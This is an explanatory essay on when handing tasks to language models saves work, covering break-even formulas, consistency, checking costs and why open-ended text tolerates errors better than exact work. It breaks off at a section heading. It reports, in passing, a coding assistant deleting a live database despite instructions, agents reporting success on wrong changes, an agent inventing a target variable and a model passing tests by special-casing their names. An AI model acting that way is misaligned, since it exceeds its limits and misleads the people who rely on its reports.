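# Which tasks language models do reliably enough to save you work, and why open-ended text differs from exact work

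## What counts as beating doing the task yourself

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to text. People use them, mostly through chat services like ChatGPT and Claude, to draft letters, summarise documents, write code, do sums and, increasingly, operate other software. The models make mistakes, and someone has to find and fix them. Handing a task to a model therefore saves you work only when asking for the result, checking it and fixing it take less effort in total than doing the task yourself.

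A model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers shape these probabilities by training the model on a huge amount of text, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Because the program usually picks each token partly at random, the same request can produce a different reply each time. The model needs tools to consult a source or run a calculator, because this procedure does neither.

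An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for office tasks. At each turn, the model writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it, such as a booking number and a new date. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model continues from. This lets a program that only writes text change a customer's record. OpenAI lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among the uses of its model GPT-6 Astra.

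### Two ways of working, each followed to the end

Whether using a model beats doing the task yourself depends on all the work each approach takes before somebody can use the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test built from professional work in 44 occupations, lays out the steps of working with a model. An expert asks the model, reviews the output, asks again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task herself if nothing usable comes back. OpenAI's announcement of the test, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), reported that the models were roughly 100 times faster than the experts, but noted that this counted only the models' running time. With the expert's reviewing and redoing included, the GDPval estimate for GPT-5 is a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times, according to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026).

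Lijo gives a good example of what timing a task can miss. Two analysts use the same model to draft the same one-page brief, which takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six, but leaves the two wrong figures in the brief. Somebody else often has to deal with such errors later, so a model can save its user time and still create more work for the office than it saved.

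On very small tasks, a chatbot may not save time even when its answer is perfect. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people simple tasks such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medalists. Participants expected a chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, too little to distinguish from chance. On the easier versions, people took longer with the chatbot (70.2 seconds) than without it (60.2 seconds). Writing the request alone took 48.7 seconds on average across the tasks, which a more accurate chatbot would not shorten.

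For some tasks, saved time is the wrong measure. In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes work from exercise with the example of a forklift, which is useful in a warehouse but not for someone lifting weights to get stronger. He assigns his students policy memos because writing them teaches the students to think, so having a model write the memo defeats the purpose, however good the memo is. Everything below concerns tasks done for their results rather than for practice.

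### Open-ended text, exact tasks and actions

How much error a task tolerates depends a lot on how many different outputs would be acceptable. An open-ended text task produces text and has many acceptable outputs, as with a draft, a summary or a rewrite. An exact task has one right result or a narrow set of them, as with a calculation, a ledger entry or an edit that must leave the rest of a document unchanged. In an action task, the model changes something outside the conversation, such as files, bookings, accounts or websites.

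Whether a task is linguistic is a poor guide to whether a language model will do it well. A contract clause is language, yet a lawyer who needs "thirty days after receipt" cannot use "about a month after delivery". Programmers write code in languages too, and one misplaced character can stop a program from running. Many jobs also mix open-ended and exact work. The writer of a summary can choose the wording and the order, but any figure that differs from the report's is wrong. An email changes from open-ended text to an action when the agent, rather than the user, sends it. So how to classify a task depends on the job and on how much of it the user hands over.

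Four examples will recur. A shop has to answer a customer's complaint. A manager wants a one-page summary of a 20-page report. A bookkeeper has to reconcile 200 ledger entries, which means matching each one to a line on the bank statement and explaining whatever does not match. A traveller wants an agent to book a trip. The checking times in the table are illustrative, not measured.

| Task | Class | Acceptable outputs | How errors show | Time to check | Undoing a mistake |
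|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a complaint | Open-ended text | Very many | A wrong tone shows on reading; a promise the shop cannot keep shows only to someone who knows the case | 2 minutes | Free before sending; afterwards a second letter, perhaps a refund |
| Summary of a 20-page report | Open-ended text | Many | An unsupported statement shows only beside the report; an omission leaves no trace in the summary | 10 minutes for spot checks, 40 to read the report | Easy until a reader acts on it |
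| Reconciliation of 200 entries | Exact | One, apart from layout | Totals that disagree reveal some errors; errors that cancel out stay hidden | 1 minute for the totals, over an hour for every entry | Easy until the accounts close; then a correcting entry |
| Booked trip | Action | Several itineraries, but one right name and one set of dates | In the confirmation, if someone reads it; otherwise at the airport | 3 minutes | Depends on the fare; sometimes impossible |

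Checking the summary fully means reading the report, which is most of the work the manager hoped to avoid. The trip is quick to check, but checking it is far more useful before the agent pays than after.

### What "reliable" can mean

People call a model reliable in at least four senses, and a model can do well in one and badly in another.

Reliability usually means average success, or how often the output is good enough over many tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge model outputs on text-based tasks from their own occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A user would compare a figure like this with the break-even rate, the acceptance rate above which the model takes less of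 her time than working alone. She can't tell from an average whether the model will manage the particular job she has.

Consistency means succeeding on every one of several attempts at the same task. Li and colleagues ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds and changes to bookings, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every attempt had had an independent two-in-three chance of success, the model would have solved almost no task all 20 times, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks, about half the set. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts but solved only 10.9% of the tasks every time, so it failed at least once on nearly nine tasks in ten. A user can therefore learn which tasks not to give Claude Opus 5, whereas Qwen3.8-27B may fail almost any task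 on one attempt and complete it on another.

Studies disagree about how inconsistent models are. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of dependent software calls, the leading models' rate of success on all five attempts was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, while GPT-5.4-mini's was 26.3 points below. Succeeding on all five attempts is easier than succeeding on all 20, which may explain part of the difference from Li's results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, but it measured consistency differently. For a task that a model solves a fraction *p* of the time, its score is (2*p* − 1)², which is zero when the model succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so a high score doesn't show that a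 model is useful.

Severity is how much harm a failure does. A success rate counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as equal failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and they keep severity out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. The complaint and the trip differ in severity, because a clumsy sentence does the shop little harm, while a flight on the wrong date can cost the whole fare.

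The remaining sense is visibility, meaning whether anyone can tell that a failure has happened. To decide which outputs to check, a user needs the model to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence after each task, and found that recent models had generally improved in this respect on a customer-service test but not noticeably on a test of general research tasks. Recent models' ratings did match their overall success rates better than those of earlier models. Agents can also hide failures. About a tenth of the failures that Li and colleagues analysed, averaged over the models, were changes that went through but were wrong, and the agent sometimes reported success. For Opus 5 the share was 2%.

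These distinctions matter most when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone. When the agent is an assistant, a person is supposed to catch its errors.

### It depends on who is asking

How well that person catches them varies a great deal. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals the same agent and half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up that record from the same variables it then used to predict it, so its reported accuracy of around 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks contained this flaw. Participants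 who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem up and questioned the output, and they got less done. With 20 participants, the result is only suggestive, as Ma and colleagues accept. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people taking a test with an AI assistant, where experts were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements.

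Experts also have less to gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers, whose productivity rose by 15% on average with an AI assistant. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers, and the quality of work by the most experienced occasionally fell.

So the same model may be worth using for an expert but not a novice, or the reverse, and it is not obvious in advance which. A bookkeeper who reconciles 200 entries in an hour may do better alone. A shop owner who would need all day could gain a lot from the same output, but only if she can tell whether it is right, which she is likely to be bad at. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which arbitrarily small differences in the ability to check output can lead workers to sharply different ways of working.

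### Current models and older studies

In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call an impressive improvement but overrated. Most people will use a cheaper model for their daily work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday tasks, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Sol in the same role.

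Hardly any published study tested these models. GDPval covers models only up to GPT-5 and its 2025 rivals, and Ma's participants worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models can reverse a result. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, had found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers by 20%. In a February 2026 progress report, it judged that newer models speed programmers up, though by an uncertain amount, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. Old failure rates are therefore more often too high than too low. But newer models are not better at everything. On Li's business tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of attempts and the later GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and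 none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Kinds of evidence

Expert ratings come closest to measuring the acceptance rate, the share of outputs a user would take without redoing the work. They overstate how well the model would do at work when the test supplies things that real work does not. Murray points out in *How will AI automation hit* that the models in the study by Mertens and colleagues received all the information they needed, which somebody has to collect at work. Raters can also miss errors in text that reads well. Factual audits are better at finding these because the auditor compares each statement with its source and counts the fidelity errors, which are statements the source does not support and omissions that change the meaning. However, an audit does not show whether the user would have minded those errors.

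For exact and action tasks, researchers can write tests that a computer marks. These tests are easy to repeat, so they give the best evidence on consistency, but they don't measure review time because no person takes part. Timed experiments include review time. They randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without a model, so they compare the two directly, at least until timing stops. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need a different experiment, in which they already know where the errors are.

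Usage records show which tasks people give to language models and keep giving them, at a scale no experiment can match, but not how long the work would have taken otherwise. People can be surveyed about this, but their estimates of time are poor. Lijo notes that the programmers in METR's early-2025 study misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points.

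## The arithmetic of when handing over a task saves time

The appendix to GDPval contains a simple calculation of when a model saves time. Patwardhan and colleagues begin with an expert who tries the model once and does the whole task herself if she rejects the output. Write *M* for the model's running time, *R* for her review time, *H* for the time the task takes her alone, and *w* for the acceptance rate. She spends *M* + *R* on every task, and on a share 1 − *w* of them she spends *H* as well. Her expected time is therefore

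*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

which is less than *H* when

*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H*.

The right-hand side is the break-even rate. When the model runs quickly, this rate is roughly the review time divided by the time the task takes by hand. If reviewing takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a model that fails four times in five still saves time, but if reviewing takes as long as the work, even a perfect model saves no time.

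### GDPval's figures

The paper's averages come from 220 tasks. Experts reported how long each task takes, and other experts checked their figures, giving an average *H* of 404 minutes. Software timed graders the first time they assessed each task, giving an average *R* of 109 minutes. GPT-5 ran for about 4.5 minutes per task, so its break-even rate is (109 + 4.5)/404, or 28%. The table shows the results for four OpenAI models, all now outdated.

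| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model time only | Speed-up, one try and then do it yourself | Speed-up, retrying until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o ran the fastest of the four models, but it was the only one that would have made the work take longer. An expert who tried it first would have spent 464 minutes on the average task instead of 404. Trying GPT-5 first would have saved 44 minutes.

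Models have since improved, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, counting ties with the expert as well as wins. If 84.9% of its work were accepted, and running and review times were the same as for GPT-5, the expert would be 2.3 times as fast. Better models can't raise this much further, because someone still has to review the work. Lijo points out that even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.56 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law: the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work with AI agents, where the slow part is whatever still needs a person's thought, and adding more agents doesn't speed that part up.

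The GDPval estimate is rough. The win rate counts only outputs that graders preferred to the expert's, but a user would also accept a draft as good as her own, and often one slightly worse, so the true acceptance rate was higher. The review time could be too high or too low. Graders compared at least two pieces of work on a task they had not set, which takes longer than reading one draft you asked for, but they did not have to vouch for every figure. *H* is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the mean for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours, which would put break-even near 20%.

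The calculation also multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, which overstates the time saved because GPT-5 and its rivals did best on short tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on a one-hour task and fails on an eleven-hour one. Its acceptance rate is 50% and the average task takes six hours, so the formula gives a saving of three hours per task before review, but the actual saving is half an hour.

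### Trying again

Instead of doing the task herself after a failure, the expert can ask again. If attempts are independent, the chance that she needs attempt number *k* is (1 − *w*)ᵏ⁻¹, because all the earlier ones must have failed. Suppose she gives up after *n* attempts. Adding up the attempts gives an expected time of

(*M* + *R*) × [1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ] / *w* + (1 − *w*)ⁿ*H*.

As *n* grows, this approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*, the cost of one attempt times the average number of attempts, which is how Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the table's last column. Subtracting *H* from the formula shows what retrying can achieve:

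[1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ] × [(*M* + *R*)/*w* − *H*].

The first factor is always positive, so whether the expert gains or loses depends on the sign of the second, which changes at the same break-even rate as before. Retrying therefore makes a gain or a loss larger but never turns one into the other. With retries, GPT-5 goes from 1.12× to 1.39× and GPT-4o from 0.87× to 0.46×.

All this depends on the attempts being independent. At the other extreme, suppose that GPT-5 always succeeds on 39% of tasks and always fails on the rest. A second attempt then only adds another review to the tasks that fail. Allowing two tries cuts the expected time from 360 minutes to 333 if the attempts are independent, but raises it to 429 if the same tasks fail every time, which is longer than the expert would take without the model. A retry saves time only if the model's success rate on tasks it has already failed is above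 the same 28% threshold.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports four runs per task with the model GLM 5.2. The output was worth $93.42 if one success in four runs counted as solving a task, and $57.12 if all four had to succeed, so about three fifths of the value came from tasks that never needed a retry. A single run was worth about $76 on average, and three more runs added less than a quarter to that. Claude Opus 5's failures on Li's business tasks were also concentrated in particular tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues note, however, that a professional who asks again will usually say what was wrong, which should raise the success rate above that of repeating the same request, and will review faster as she gets to know the task.

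*The Futzing Fraction* (Glyph, 2025) arrives at nearly the same formula from a programmer's experience. The numerator is the time to write a request, run the model and check the output, plus the model's price converted into working time. The denominator is the success rate times *H*. A result below 1 means the model is worth using. Without the writing time and the price, the fraction is the reciprocal of the table's last column, so GPT-5's 1.39× becomes 0.72. In Glyph's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt takes five minutes to write, one to run and five to check. The fraction is 0.49 if the model needs two attempts on average, 0.98 if it needs four and 1.22 if it needs five.

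Glyph thinks people will get these inputs wrong in a predictable direction. People easily forget ten minutes lost on a useless answer, but they remember an answer that saved four hours, even if it came after six hours of ten-minute attempts. Those who estimate from memory will therefore overestimate the success rate and underestimate the checking time. Setting a time limit before starting is an easy way to guard against this. Glyph also claims that success rates start at 50% and go down from there, which was already debatable in 2025 and is wrong for many tasks now.

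### The price of a correct answer

The same division works for money. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the price of one attempt by the chance that it is correct, which gives the expected price of a correct answer. If a model never gets a problem right, the price is infinite. The paper then compares the cheapest model's expected price with the cost of hiring an expert. This is a good way to choose between models when a computer can mark the answers, but the paper's main results leave out the cost of checking.

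Erol and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that guesses at random on a four-option test. It is right a quarter of the time, so it needs about four guesses to produce a correct answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, guessing brought the cost down to about $0.0002 per question, against $8.07 for the best real model with an expert as the fallback. The guesser's cost is so low only because the calculation assumes that somebody can pick out the correct guess for free. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding random guessers, requiring repeated success or charging for failures. A person using a model at work can correct for the same problem by counting the time spent checking.

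### What the formula leaves out

GDPval gave the models finished requests, so its calculation leaves out the time spent writing them, *S*. If each request had taken the expert half an hour to write, GPT-5's break-even rate would rise from 28% to 36%, close to its actual win rate. Shorter requests reduce *S* but can also lower *w*. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result.

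The model's running time counts against the user only if she has to wait for it. In GDPval, leaving out GPT-5's 4.5 minutes lowers the break-even rate by only about one percentage point. With long-running agents, waiting matters a lot. If an agent spends three hours on an eight-hour task and a person reviews the result in one, the break-even rate is 50% if she waits for the agent, but 12.5% if she does other work in the meantime. Some people already work this way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, had three or more agents running at once at some point each week.

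Failed output is also often worth repairing. If a repair takes *F* minutes, the expected time is *S* + *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*F*, which can be far less than the GDPval formula gives. If each repair took one hour, GPT-5's speed-up would be 2.7× instead of 1.12×. Lijo treats the repair time as unknown, anywhere from nothing to a full redo, and concludes only that the speed-up was between 1.12× and 3.56×. The lower figure is a cautious estimate, provided the review catches every error.

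Reviews don't catch every error, and missed errors take time to fix later. Lijo's method is to divide the minutes saved per task by the number of extra missed errors per task, which gives the repair time per error at which the saving disappears. This avoids having to agree on how bad an error is. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using if fixing an error takes less than 600 minutes. A typo in an internal memo would take far less than that to fix, but a wrong figure in a signed contract could take more.

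Estimating the cost of an error is harder. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) does this for medical diagnosis by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit. The result is $333 per error, although the paper also quotes about $1,000. Either figure is surely too low for most purposes, since it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. This doesn't undermine the paper's broader conclusion that, on difficult mathematics questions, the more expensive reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, as long as the longer wait didn't matter.

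How long errors take to deal with later also determines how long to spend looking for them. In Lijo's mathematical model, the chance of finding an error rises with checking time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to fix and 600 to deal with later if missed, checking is worthwhile when more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain one. Showing that a model errs less often than that requires checking 352 drafts in a row and finding no errors. While the error rate is above 0.85%, someone who knows it checks a better model's drafts for less time, so she finishes sooner but misses as many errors as before. Someone who thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does will check for another 12 minutes less per task, but lose 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra errors she missed. The exact numbers depend on how the chance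 of finding an error is assumed to rise with checking time, but Lijo shows that too much trust makes people faster and less accurate under any such assumption.

The last term missing from the calculation is the person's own mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert's own version is always acceptable, and Erol and colleagues assume something similar. If experts also make mistakes, only the errors that the model adds should count against it, and a model that prevents more errors than it introduces can be worth using even when it saves no time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* includes both the person's and the model's error rates, and works through the records of one clinician reading 38 patient cases. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them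 in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The help made the clinician faster but slightly less accurate, although the differences amount to two or three cases and are useful only as an illustration.

AI can also lower the average time staff spend on each task while making customers wait longer on average. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses the same rule, that review plus the expected rework must take less time than doing the task by hand, but looks at tasks waiting in line for the same person. A few tasks may take very long because a missed error comes back as a big repair, and everything in line behind that repair has to wait.

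### A complaint and a ledger

The shop's complaint and the bookkeeper's 200 ledger entries show how much two tasks can differ. In the table, every input is illustrative except the ledger's acceptance rate, and a failed output has to be redone from scratch by hand.

| | Reply to a complaint | Reconciliation of 200 entries |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Writing the request | 1.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
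| Waiting for the model | 0.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Checking | 2 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Break-even rate | 20% | 91% |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 38% |
| Expected time with the model | 8 minutes | 122 minutes |
| Time saved | 12 minutes | −42 minutes |

Handing over the complaint saves time comfortably, even with less favourable numbers. If one reply in 25 makes a promise the shop can't keep, and each of these takes 90 minutes to sort out, the expected saving falls from 12 minutes to 8.4. The acceptance rate could drop to 40% and using the model would still save a little time. The saving is larger if the owner can fix most bad drafts by changing a sentence.

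The ledger's 38% comes from *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test built on professional workbooks. The best of the 20 model configurations tested, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. Matching entries to a bank statement is probably easier than much of that work, so the bookkeeper might do better than 38%. But even at an acceptance rate of 90%, using the model takes 81 minutes, one more than working by hand, because checking every entry takes nearly as long as matching it. If fixing a bad reconciliation takes ten minutes instead of 80, the bookkeeper still saves less than a minute at the 38% rate.

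Checking less would make a real difference to the time saved, which makes it tempting. Suppose the bookkeeper checks only the totals, which takes a minute and catches half of the faulty reconciliations. The job now takes 34 minutes on average, a saving of 46, but about 31% of the finished ledgers are wrong. By Lijo's calculation, this is worthwhile only if a wrong ledger takes less than 150 minutes to correct. A bookkeeper who finds the mistake the same afternoon might correct it in that time, but this is much less likely once the accounts have closed.

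### Bowman's three conditions

*Against Vibes* (Bowman, March 2026) proposes judging a generative model's usefulness by three things: how much effort it takes to state the task compared with doing it, how much effort it takes to verify the result compared with verifying one made by hand, and how much the process matters compared with the product. The first compares *S* with *H*. The second corrects GDPval's arithmetic, which leaves out the checking that a person's own work often needs. If the expert's version needed the same 109 minutes of review as the model's, break-even would fall from 28% to 22%.

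A faster model doesn't change whether a task meets the third condition. Schneier's students write memos to learn, and Bowman adds cases in which the product itself depends on how someone made it. For example, a company may forbid its engineers to contribute to outside projects because it fears disputes over who owns the code. Nobody can tell by reading a program whether its author followed that rule.

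Handing over a task clearly saved Bowman time in one case and clearly wasted it in another. In the first, he had forgotten the name of a program he wanted to install, so he asked a model to "install that x11 fake gui thing". Doing it himself would have meant searching for the name, finding out what his operating system called it and looking up the right command, which he could recognise at a glance. Another time, he spent eight hours trying to get Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that translated his own notation for grammars into code. The program passed his tests, partly by treating the names in them as special cases, but was otherwise useless. He estimates that a correct version needed 300 to 400 lines, which he could have written himself in less time. Newer models might well manage it, but he would still have had to explain the notation he had invented and then read the code.

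### When checking repeats the work

For some tasks, checking the output means doing the work yourself. Bowman's example is a web search. If you don't know the answer, you have to find credible sources to verify the model's reply, and then you no longer need the reply. *R* is then as large as *H*, so break-even is at least 100%, and even a more accurate model won't save you time as long as you check its output. Glyph argues that quick checks don't work either, because a model that has learned every profession's vocabulary sounds like an expert even when it is wrong.

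Many outputs, though not all, are much quicker to recognise as good than to produce. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes a minute of multiplication. The install command was also quicker to check than to produce, and so is the complaint reply, because the owner knows what happened and what the shop can offer. A factual answer can be quick to check too if it points to the exact passage that supports it, because reading a paragraph takes less time than finding it, but this check won't show whether a better source says the opposite.

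Users can also skip checking. If verifying an answer takes 20 minutes, the model is wrong one time in ten, and a wrong answer wastes an hour, skipping the check loses only six minutes on average. For many everyday questions, it makes sense to accept the answer and the occasional mistake. This only works if users know roughly how often the model is wrong and how much a mistake would matter, and people who ask about unfamiliar subjects often know neither.

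How easily someone can recognize correct output depends on the reader as well as the task. Bowman could approve the command because he had seen many like it. He knows C less well, and says he would be far better off writing it himself than checking a model's C for errors. He also warns that as output gets closer to correct, the remaining errors get harder to spot. A reader can also recognize that everything in the summary of the 20-page report is correct and still miss that it left out a warning.

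## Theories of why open-ended text tolerates errors better than exact work

In *Are better models better?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) separates questions that have better and worse answers from questions that have only right and wrong ones. A better model writes better copy about your new product, and you can spot the mistakes because you know the product. A better model is also more likely to give you the right figure from a table, but that doesn't help much when you can't tell whether the figure is right.

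In an example from his own work, Evans asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how many people in the United States worked as elevator operators in 1980. The census counted 21,982, but ChatGPT gave a different specific number. Evans pointed it to the census, gave it the document and told it where to look, but he never got the right figure. An agent built on a current model might well find it. He was more bothered that, as with Bowman's web search, he could judge an answer only by doing all the work himself.

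This argument combines two explanations, that open-ended questions have many acceptable answers and that mistakes are easy to see. Other researchers point to how much the steps of a task depend on one another, or to the text that models learn from. All four explanations fit the shop's complaint and the bookkeeper's ledger, so those examples can't show which is right. Spelling, long calculations and mathematical proofs are more useful tests because the explanations lead to different predictions about them.

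### Many outputs are acceptable

A model gives every possible output some probability. The acceptance rate *w* is the total probability of the outputs the user would accept:

*w* = Σ *P*(*x*), summed over every acceptable output *x*.

Loosening the requirements adds outputs to this sum, which can raise *w* but never lower it. A shop that will send any polite and accurate reply can use more drafts than one that insists on a particular wording. If this is the main reason models do well on open-ended text, their success should rise with the number of acceptable outputs.

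Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect something similar. They compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model can do the judging if you count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half errors, and call the share it misjudges *m*. The rate at which the model produces errors is then at least

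2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, which should be small after the first stage of training.

Suppose somebody's birthday appears nowhere in the training data. No pattern predicts it, so the judge does no better than a coin toss and *m* is close to a half. Because there are also 364 wrong dates for the one right date, the minimum error rate is close to 100% unless the model declines to name a date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

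For a reply to a complaint, |*V*| could easily be larger than |*E*|, and then the formula sets no minimum for errors. The model may still make them, but the formula doesn't imply that it must. Any delivery date in the reply still has to be exactly right, just as a birthday does.

Spelling is the strongest counterexample, because models rarely misspell words even though most words have one correct spelling and a huge number of wrong ones. In the terms of Kalai and colleagues, spelling has a pattern that a model can learn, so *m* is small. Counting letters also has one right answer, but the models they tested in 2025 were bad at it. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten attempts. The number of acceptable outputs can't explain this difference, because both tasks usually have only one. A model can put 99% of its probability on a single right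 answer, and it can also put most of its probability on bad drafts when many good ones exist.

### Steps depend less on one another

The fourth sentence of a summary can be fine even if the third is wrong. In a ledger with a running balance, a mistake on the third line makes every later balance wrong too. Sequential dependence is the degree to which each step of a task needs the earlier steps to be right, and the simplest model of it assumes that any mistake ruins the result. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

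*pⁿ*.

If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.99, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. A 50-sentence draft with the same 1% error rate averages 0.5 bad sentences, and a reader can correct a bad sentence without changing the rest.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

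*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*.

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks tiny on short questions can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

Their experiment showed that real models can do worse than this. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step got worse as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and found that the more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the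 model made. Using a larger model didn't fix this, but letting the model reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432.

### Tasks that do not come in steps

Most work doesn't come divided into countable steps. Mertens and colleagues therefore start from the time *T* that a task takes a person, and suppose that it contains

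*N* = *N*₀*T*^*γ*

critical steps, all of which have to go right. The exponent *γ* says how fast critical steps accumulate. If *γ* is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many of them. If *γ* is 0.25, it has fewer than twice as many, because most of the extra work consists of things that can go slightly wrong without harm.

How many critical steps a model gets through before its first fatal mistake varies from one attempt to the next. Mertens and colleagues assume that this number follows a log-logistic distribution, which on a logarithmic scale looks like a bell curve with somewhat heavy tails, and call its spread *σ*. An attempt succeeds if the model gets through all *N* steps. The probability of success *P* then satisfies

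ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *α* − (*γ*/*σ*) log₁₀ *T*,

where *α* depends on the model and the type of work. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Plotted against the logarithm of the task's length, it is a straight line with slope −*γ*/*σ*, which gets steeper as sequential dependence rises.

Mertens and colleagues measured a slope of −0.27 on text-based work, compared with −1.08 on METR's mostly exact software and research tasks. Making a task with a 60% success rate ten times as long would lower the rate to 53% with the flatter slope and 34% with the steeper one. Under simple compounding, the rate would drop below 1%.

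That fits the idea that steps in open-ended work depend less on one another, but doesn't prove it. The slope depends only on the ratio of *γ* to *σ*, so a line can also be flat because performance varies a lot for reasons unrelated to length. Mertens and colleagues present their derivation as one possible basis for the curve. They get similar results from another formula, *P* = exp(−*CT*^*κ*), in which fatal mistakes occur at random during the work and *C* and *κ* are constants. When *κ* is 1, this is the simple compounding formula with time in place of steps.

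### Errors that are not independent

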